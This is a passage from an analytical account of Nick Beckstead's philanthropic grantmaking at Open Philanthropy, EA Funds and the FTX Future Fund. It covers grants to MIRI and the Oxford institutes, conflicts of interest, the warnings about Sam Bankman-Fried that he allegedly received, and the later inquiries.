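The outside reviewers of 2016 had never seen this result, so the new review did not simply contradict theirs. How far it should have changed Open Philanthropy's view depends on how many people the staff had asked. In 2017 Dewey estimated a chance of around 10% that this kind of research would prove very helpful, given the other research under way. Suppose, as an invented example, that an outstanding researcher would praise the work 60% of the time if it were valuable and 20% if it were not. One favourable review would then raise Dewey's 10% to 25%. But if Open Philanthropy had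 asked five such people and learned only that at least one was enthusiastic, the 10% would rise to about 14%, because at least one of the five would probably praise the work even if it were not valuable. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was comparably excited, but it did not say how many people it had asked.

A reviewer can also admire a piece of mathematics without knowing whether it will make AI safer. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research. It claimed only that MIRI had a nontrivial chance of producing something extremely valuable, and one well-qualified enthusiast is reasonable support for such a modest claim.

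The review gives less support to the size of the increase, from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, and Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant on the review alone. It had already funded other work on AI risk, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement. It had also begun aiming to provide about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year, and the money depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. This condition protects a grantee from relying on one funder and gives other donors a partial veto. But it ties the size of the grant to the grantee's plans, regardless of the funder's view of the research. The three-year term also committed money well past the date set for the reassessment,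 which seems hard to justify from a single new opinion.

### When the committee set the amounts

From 2019, Open Philanthropy let the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of its grants to MIRI by averaging the members' votes. The February 2019 grant was $2,652,500 over two years, including a supplement added that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. It was in addition to the 2017 grant. The April 2020 grant was $7,703,750, MIRI's largest from Open Philanthropy up to then.

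Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)* gives no new argument for the larger sum. The staff saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and the committee set the amount by averaging its members' judgments. No single line of reasoning explained that average, so outsiders did not get the kind of explanation they had been given in 2016. The four general support grants came to about $14.6 million. Beckstead investigated $4.25 million of that, and the committee set the rest.

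Open Philanthropy hoped that involving more people would make its judgments less idiosyncratic. Averaging does this best when people form their judgments separately, but the committee's members talked before voting, so a persuasive member could have shifted everyone's figure. A similar problem came up in Sempere (2022), *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, in which participants estimated how many times more valuable one grant had been than another. Sempere concluded that it might have been better if they had formed their own judgments before reading anyone's subjective summary. Discussion also spreads facts that only one member knows, which is an advantage over voting separately.

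### The grants that built institutions

Beckstead funded the growth of most of the other large recipients in this part of his work. He investigated nearly all of the main grants until mid-2018.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | £1,620,452 | Beckstead |
| Future of Humanity Institute | July 2018 | up to £13,428,434 over three years | Beckstead |
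| Global Priorities Institute | February 2018 | £2,410,953 over five years | Beckstead |
| Future of Life Institute | May 2017 | $100,000 | Beckstead |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2018 | $250,000 over two years | Beckstead |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | March 2017 | $2.5 million | Beckstead |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | March 2018 | $5 million | Karnofsky |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | June 2018 | £2 million | Beckstead |
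| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2019 | $2,756,250 | Committee |

The Future of Humanity Institute, where Beckstead had once worked, planned to put £1 million of its 2017 grant into reserves. It operated on about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly, and had only £327,000 in unrestricted funds. With a year's funding in reserve, it could offer people jobs without waiting for a grant. The rest of the money was for junior staff. The case for the grant also covered an earlier award to hire Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist.

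Beckstead thought Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis to date of the risks from advanced AI, and saw more work from Bostrom as a key possible benefit. But Open Philanthropy (2017) also noted that more money might achieve little, because much of the institute's most influential work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding and who gave junior researchers relatively little guidance.

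The 2018 award was far larger, at up to about £4.5 million a year, more than four times the institute's income in 2017. Open Philanthropy lists the award's subjects as AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy (the study of how present choices affect the very long run). The largest parts were for a training programme under the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, and for recruiting and retaining staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Funding programmes that did not depend on Bostrom's attention was a sensible response to the earlier worry, though Open Philanthropy did not present it as one. Open Philanthropy committed about $12.3 million and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. It reported that the committee later set the amounts of two more grants, totalling about £1.3 million, for the institute's Research Scholars Programme.

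The Global Priorities Institute, led by Greaves, was a new Oxford centre for academic research on how to do the most good. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* (2018), Beckstead's grant paid for three early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff and a larger office. The amount includes a supplement from August 2019. The five-year term was long by Open Philanthropy's standards, but it suited a centre that had to recruit academics before it had published much.

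The Future of Life Institute, which does research and outreach on catastrophic risks, received much less. Open Philanthropy said the $100,000 it gave in 2017 was mainly to help the institute run a call for technical research proposals on AI risk. It had given the same amount once before, when its staff were impressed by the institute's past work but had some reservations about the institute's plans (*Future of Life Institute General Support*). Dewey investigated another $100,000 grant after Beckstead's second.

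### A trustee investigating his own charity

The Centre for Effective Altruism presented a different difficulty because Beckstead had been one of its three founding trustees, as a colleague recalled in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*. A trustee is supposed to look after the charity's interests and a grant investigator the funder's. The two roles can lead to different views of how much the charity needs, or whether its management deserves more money.

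Open Philanthropy's policy was to tell the people who approved grants about such relationships. It did not want to exclude grantees whom its staff knew, because it believed that doing so would make it miss some of its best opportunities. In August 2017, the month it published the page on the first of these grants, it generally stopped disclosing relationships to the public and removed most earlier disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. The public therefore learned of the trusteeship from the Centre, which mentioned it in 2017 and again in *Open Philanthropy Project grant renewal*.

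Open Philanthropy later published a stricter procedure that lets its legal team require an independent reviewer or take an investigator off a case. There is no public evidence that these steps existed in 2017. Beckstead did not withdraw from investigating either grant, and Open Philanthropy has not said publicly whether anyone else checked his work.

In its published case for the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) criticised the Centre's past conferences, research and overly aggressive marketing. It also estimated that pledges made through Giving What We Can, then one of the Centre's projects, would lead to at least $150 million in donations that would not otherwise have happened. The Centre had spent less than $5 million in its history, so this implied a return of at least $30 in donations for every dollar spent. Much of that return depended on people keeping their pledges for decades.

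Beckstead also made predictions, including a 71% chance that Giving What We Can would have between 3,500 and 5,000 members at the start of 2018, up from about 2,500. Anyone could check that prediction. He also gave a 70% chance that he would think the 2017 conferences were better run than the 2016 ones, which is a weak test because he was a trustee. By the time of the £2 million renewal, Open Philanthropy was reporting updates on the Centre internally, and it did not publish a score for the predictions alongside the new grant.

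This means Beckstead's favourable opinion of the Centre deserves less weight than his opinion of an organisation run by strangers, but it isn't evidence that the grants were bad or that he gained from them. The grant amounts depended less on him after the committee began setting them in 2019, though he may have been a member.

### Evidence on field-building

The best public evidence on whether these organisations brought people into the field is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, who carried it out with Zabel, invited 242 people, and 217 replied. Staff and advisers had picked the invitees because their careers seemed likely to do unusual amounts of good, and most worked on longtermist causes or were interested in doing so. Respondents said what had most increased their expected positive impact on the world, and rated 34 organisations, authors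 and discussion groups.

Those that scored well on every measure included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, and the writings of Bostrom, Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI. MIRI itself was not among them. Most of the Centre's credit came from its conferences, which Open Philanthropy had criticised in 2017. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be over a hundred times as influential as the rest, but the points were spread much more evenly, and no single item got more than a tenth of them.

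This is decent evidence that Beckstead had backed organisations that mattered to the people Open Philanthropy hoped to reach, but weaker evidence about the effect of his grants. Most of the influence respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018, before much of the money could have had an effect. Rose acknowledged that the sample largely missed people whom the movement had put off. Some of the advisers who suggested names worked for organisations on the list. Open Philanthropy, which funded many of those organisations, could see who gave each answer. The committee that set the grants also helped its staff weight respondents by the expected value of their careers, so the weighted results partly reflect the committee's existing opinions.

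The survey also could not show what would have happened without the money, though the Centre for Effective Altruism had a rough estimate for its 2017 grant. It expected some of its larger donors to give less because of the grant, so that $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy would leave it with about $1.5 million extra that year.

### What became of the grantees

The two Oxford institutes no longer exist. The university's Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the Future of Humanity Institute's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, as 404 Media reported in *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024). A university spokesperson told the *Oxford Times* that the decision followed a review of how Oxford organises its research, and that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. Large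 reserves had protected the institute against gaps between grants but could not protect it against a decision by its host university, a risk that Open Philanthropy had not included in the reservations it published in 2017.

The Global Priorities Institute ran from 2018 to 2025, and its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals, according to its *History of GPI*. Open Philanthropy kept funding the institute after Beckstead left, and these later grants included one of about £2.1 million in February 2023.

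MIRI still operates but has largely given up the kind of work that Beckstead's reviewers assessed. Technical research was its main focus until about 2022. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, and it now mainly warns the public about the race to build superintelligent AI. MIRI (2025) reported that its 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million. The change of direction makes the large payoff that Open Philanthropy was betting on in 2017 look less likely, though it does not prove that the earlier research was worthless.

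The Centre for Effective Altruism has fared better financially. Open Philanthropy gave it about $23.2 million in general support in May 2024, more than nine times Beckstead's first grant. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the centre's separation from its parent charity, Effective Ventures. The Future of Life Institute turned increasingly to public campaigning, and in March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

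## Money he directed outside Open Philanthropy, and his move to FTX

Beckstead also directed money outside Open Philanthropy. By early 2017 he had advised a private donor for several years and managed a donor-advised fund known as the EA Giving Group. The fund was an early supporter of the Future of Life Institute; Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER); Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities; and Founders Pledge, whose members promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. Because Beckstead's support for CSER came through this fund, it doesn't appear among his Open Philanthropy grants.

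Other people with at least $5,000 to give could add to the fund by filling in a form and waiting for Beckstead to contact them. One commenter noted in 2017 that the group did not publish its total size or the amounts and dates of its grants. Outsiders could see which organisations he had picked early, but not how much the fund had mattered to those organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee, was a large recipient.

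### Two funds open to everyone

The Centre used the EA Giving Group as a rough model for EA Funds, which it launched in February 2017. Donors picked a cause and pooled their money, with no minimum gift, and a specialist chose the grants. Beckstead ran the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy ran a fund for animal welfare, and Hassenfeld of GiveWell ran one for global health.

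Critics asked early on why anyone should give money to Beckstead when he could already recommend grants from Open Philanthropy's much larger budget. The Centre replied that he would come across grants that Open Philanthropy could not easily make, such as ones too small or too urgent to take through Karnofsky and Tuna, or ones that might harm its reputation. Open Philanthropy also limited how much of an organisation's budget it would supply, and the funds could go beyond that limit.

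The Centre argued that the funds made sense even if Beckstead found no such grants. Suppose Open Philanthropy plans to give a charity $1 million, and Beckstead's fund supplies $100,000 of that instead. Open Philanthropy can cut its own grant to $900,000 and spend the difference on something else. The donors have in effect added $100,000 to Open Philanthropy's budget, and their money does as much good as the last grant that budget pays for. This was a reasonable offer to people who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement more than their own, but it had less appeal for anyone who wanted a second opinion on what deserved funding, because Beckstead would be judging grants for both the fund and Open Philanthropy.

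### Over $1 million and a single grant

By April 2018 each of Beckstead's funds had made one grant. The Long-Term Future Fund had given about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports researchers who study existential risk. The EA Community Fund had given about $83,000 to EA Sweden. The Long-Term Future Fund held over $1 million, and the EA Community Fund held almost $600,000. The Centre later found that some of its balances from that spring included donations that never arrived, so the true sums may have been lower.

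The Centre had promised donors quarterly updates. Henry Stanley, who followed the funds on the EA Forum, objected that their money was held in cash, earning no interest, with no published schedule for spending it. He cited effective altruist organisations that valued a donation a year later at 12% less than an immediate one. When he counted, the two funds had about $554,000 unspent. At that rate, holding it for a year would have cost the recipients the equivalent of roughly $67,000. The balances then rose sharply, partly because people donated some of their gains from cryptocurrency, but those later gifts had been held for less time.

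Beckstead answered in April 2018 that he was a few months behind a schedule he had never made public. He intended to spend everything by 1 July and then to make grants about once a year. He would not review unsolicited proposals from new projects run by one or two people, because he had no time to vet them properly. He sent those applicants to EA Grants, another scheme run by the Centre. He worried less about wasting money than about doing harm, since a badly chosen project could represent important ideas poorly, or carry on after it had failed and keep a better one from taking its place.

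In July Evan Gaensbauer, a member of the movement who did not give to the funds himself, published a longer complaint. He pointed out that Beckstead was sending people to EA Grants, which was closed to applications. The Centre told donors on the funds' web pages that the manager tended to back newer organisations, but Beckstead now planned to support mostly those he already knew. Bollard had paid out about $750,000 that spring and Hassenfeld about $1.5 million, though they had demanding jobs too. Gaensbauer urged donors to stop giving to Beckstead's funds until someone produced a better plan.

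Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would use up the money. He had made few before then because Open Philanthropy could pay for most of the ones he liked. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if the Centre could find someone suitable. His fear of unvetted projects was a good reason to turn small applicants away, but his critics were right that it did not justify collecting donations for work he had no time to do.

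### Why he gave up the funds

In August 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) announced that Beckstead was stepping down and published his explanation. He had expected the funds to take little extra work, because he would use them only for grants that he wanted to make but could not at Open Philanthropy. Then Open Philanthropy's spending in his fields grew faster than he had expected, and he found fewer such grants. He had mainly wanted to make his Open Philanthropy grants on effective altruism and catastrophic risks larger, but could not. He said this was a large part of the reason for his final choices in July, so much of the money probably topped up organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported.

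If he used the funds to go past Open Philanthropy's limit on its share of a charity's budget, he also weakened the limit, because a charity supported by both Open Philanthropy and a fund he ran might lose both if he changed his mind.

Beckstead also revealed in his statement that he had told the Centre he was interested in stepping down when he drafted his April update. In the update, he wrote that he expected to make grants again in 2019 but did not mention this interest. The Centre began looking for successors in late May, about two months before Gaensbauer's complaint, and later said it regretted not communicating more openly. It also withdrew its early prediction that the funds would significantly improve the average donation in the movement. Fund managers had not always found good grants that their employers would turn down, and the Centre had become more worried about leaving so many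 decisions to staff of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.

Committees took over both funds that autumn. The Centre for Effective Altruism wanted more people looking for grants to make, more published reasoning and a wider range of views, and it set three grant rounds a year. Toner, Beckstead's former colleague, joined the Long-Term Future Fund's committee. Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre, joined the committee for the EA Community Fund, which was renamed the EA Meta Fund. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser to both.

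After the change, one commenter objected that only people with a record of research in a field could judge research grants, and that Beckstead's doctorate in philosophy did not make him an expert on AI. Matt Fallshaw, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, answered that its committee would consult outside experts when it lacked the knowledge to assess a grant.

### The FTX Future Fund

In November 2021 Beckstead became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, according to his biography on the EA Forum. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out as a student to make as much money as possible and give it away. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy a month after it published the call for alignment research that he had helped write, so his colleagues had to carry it out. Zabel later became head of the effective altruism grants, which were only one part of what Beckstead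 had overseen.

The foundation's main programme for the long-term future, the FTX Future Fund, began in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could spend up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The new team consisted of Beckstead, MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan.

Their main aim for the first year was to test methods of giving that could handle far more money. Beckstead had turned away unsolicited proposals in 2018, but he and his colleagues now gave anyone three weeks to apply, and they received more than 1,700 applications. They also gave budgets to "regrantors", part-time grantmakers outside the organisation. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) states that the FTX Future Fund began with 21 regrantors and that a typical budget would range from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April the fund had more than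 100 regrantors.

The Future Fund's staff typically decided on a regrantor's proposal within 72 hours, while Open Philanthropy usually took a month or more. They checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. This took Karnofsky's preference for trusting people much further than his own organisation had. A regrantor had almost full discretion over the whole budget, compared with a tenth of it under the 50/40/10 rule.

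Regranting also partly addressed Beckstead's old worry about vetting, since someone who already knows an applicant needs less time to judge them. But knowing the applicant also makes favouritism more likely. The fund did not publish a list of its regrantors, which spared them from lobbying and flattery but made it harder for outsiders to notice if they were funding their friends.

By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

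| How the fund chose | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open applications | 69 | $27 million | about $390,000 |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | about $185,000 |
| Choices by staff | 25 | $73 million | about $2.9 million |

More than half of the money therefore went out much as it had at Open Philanthropy, in large sums to projects the staff had heard about and thought were good. Beckstead's team thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected. They estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent, and they did not plan another call in the next few months. They intended to start a proper review of the regranting programme in October, which left almost no time before FTX collapsed.

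The team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had fundamental questions about the honesty of the business that had funded them, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

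### What he had heard about Bankman-Fried

Before FTX, Bankman-Fried ran Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm he had started with Mac Aulay in 2017. In April 2018 she and three other executives offered to buy him out if he resigned. He refused, and they left along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about him in the weeks before and months after this confrontation. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* had already covered an earlier part of the story.

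Beckstead allegedly heard these warnings and later went to work for Bankman-Fried anyway. TIME's sources said that he and MacAskill were told repeatedly that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had been caught lying, refused to adopt standard business practices and had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an ongoing independent investigation. Nobody accused him or the movement's other leaders of a crime. The people who gave the warnings said they had not foreseen a fraud on this scale, which prosecutors said began in 2019.

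The evidence about Beckstead is weaker than the evidence about MacAskill. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, described on the record a conversation between Mac Aulay and MacAskill, but the magazine relied on unnamed people for what Beckstead heard. Four of them knew about the discussions, which makes it likely that someone warned him, but their accounts do not show how much detail he got or what he thought of it.

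Comments under the letter by Beckstead and colleagues suggest that warnings about Bankman-Fried may have weakened as they spread. One former Alameda employee remembered telling at least a handful of people that he belonged in a jail cell, and expected that they had taken it as hyperbole. Another commenter had asked leaders of the movement about him in 2021, and heard only that Alameda had gone through "a hard breakup" and that those who left felt cheated. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by a former employee, points out that staff who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper dealings with Alameda.

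### The inquiries

Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX while Beckstead was still a trustee. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (December 2023) reported that the lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity, including its trustees, had known of the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, added that three of Bankman-Fried's associates had testified at his trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. That testimony agrees with the lawyers' finding and is better evidence than an inquiry the charity paid for.

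But the inquiry's published conclusion covers only the fraud, not what the trustees had heard about Bankman-Fried's character. Effective Ventures acknowledged that whether the trustees knew of a crime was not the only concern, but withheld the details to protect confidences and legal privilege. It also paid FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and the foundation in 2022. A later post, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, admits that the organisation made mistakes that hurt the community.

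The British regulator, the Charity Commission, examined Beckstead's two roles, as a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity and as chief executive of the FTX Foundation. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) describes him by these roles but does not name him. It was unclear at any given time whether he and another trustee, who advised the Future Fund, were acting for the charity or for the foundation. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022. Even so, the Commission found no evidence that conflicts over the foundation's money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

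Neither inquiry settles whether Beckstead should have taken the job. FTX deceived its own investors, so ordinary checks by a charity might not have uncovered the fraud. But reports of dishonesty and poor accounting are a reason to avoid depending on someone, even if nobody suspects him of theft. One commenter under the resignation letter had distrusted Bankman-Fried but still accepted a Future Fund grant for his organisation, reasoning that funders who were more honest could then spend their money elsewhere. He chose a different lender for a property purchase because he did not want a long-term tie to FTX. Beckstead's tie was much closer than a grantee's, and hundreds of projects came to rely on the fund he ran. If he received the warnings that TIME described, he had good reason to press for outside checks on FTX before encouraging people to plan around its money. It is not publicly known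 whether he did.

He stayed on the boards of Effective Ventures until 23 August 2023, although he had recused himself the previous November from all business connected with FTX's collapse. Effective Ventures said he left because the collapse affected so many decisions that he could no longer contribute enough. One critic asked why this had taken more than nine months to settle, when the charity badly needed active trustees.

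Beckstead later became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. He then founded the Secure AI Project, an AI policy organisation, and was leading it as of February 2025, according to his page *About Me* (2025).
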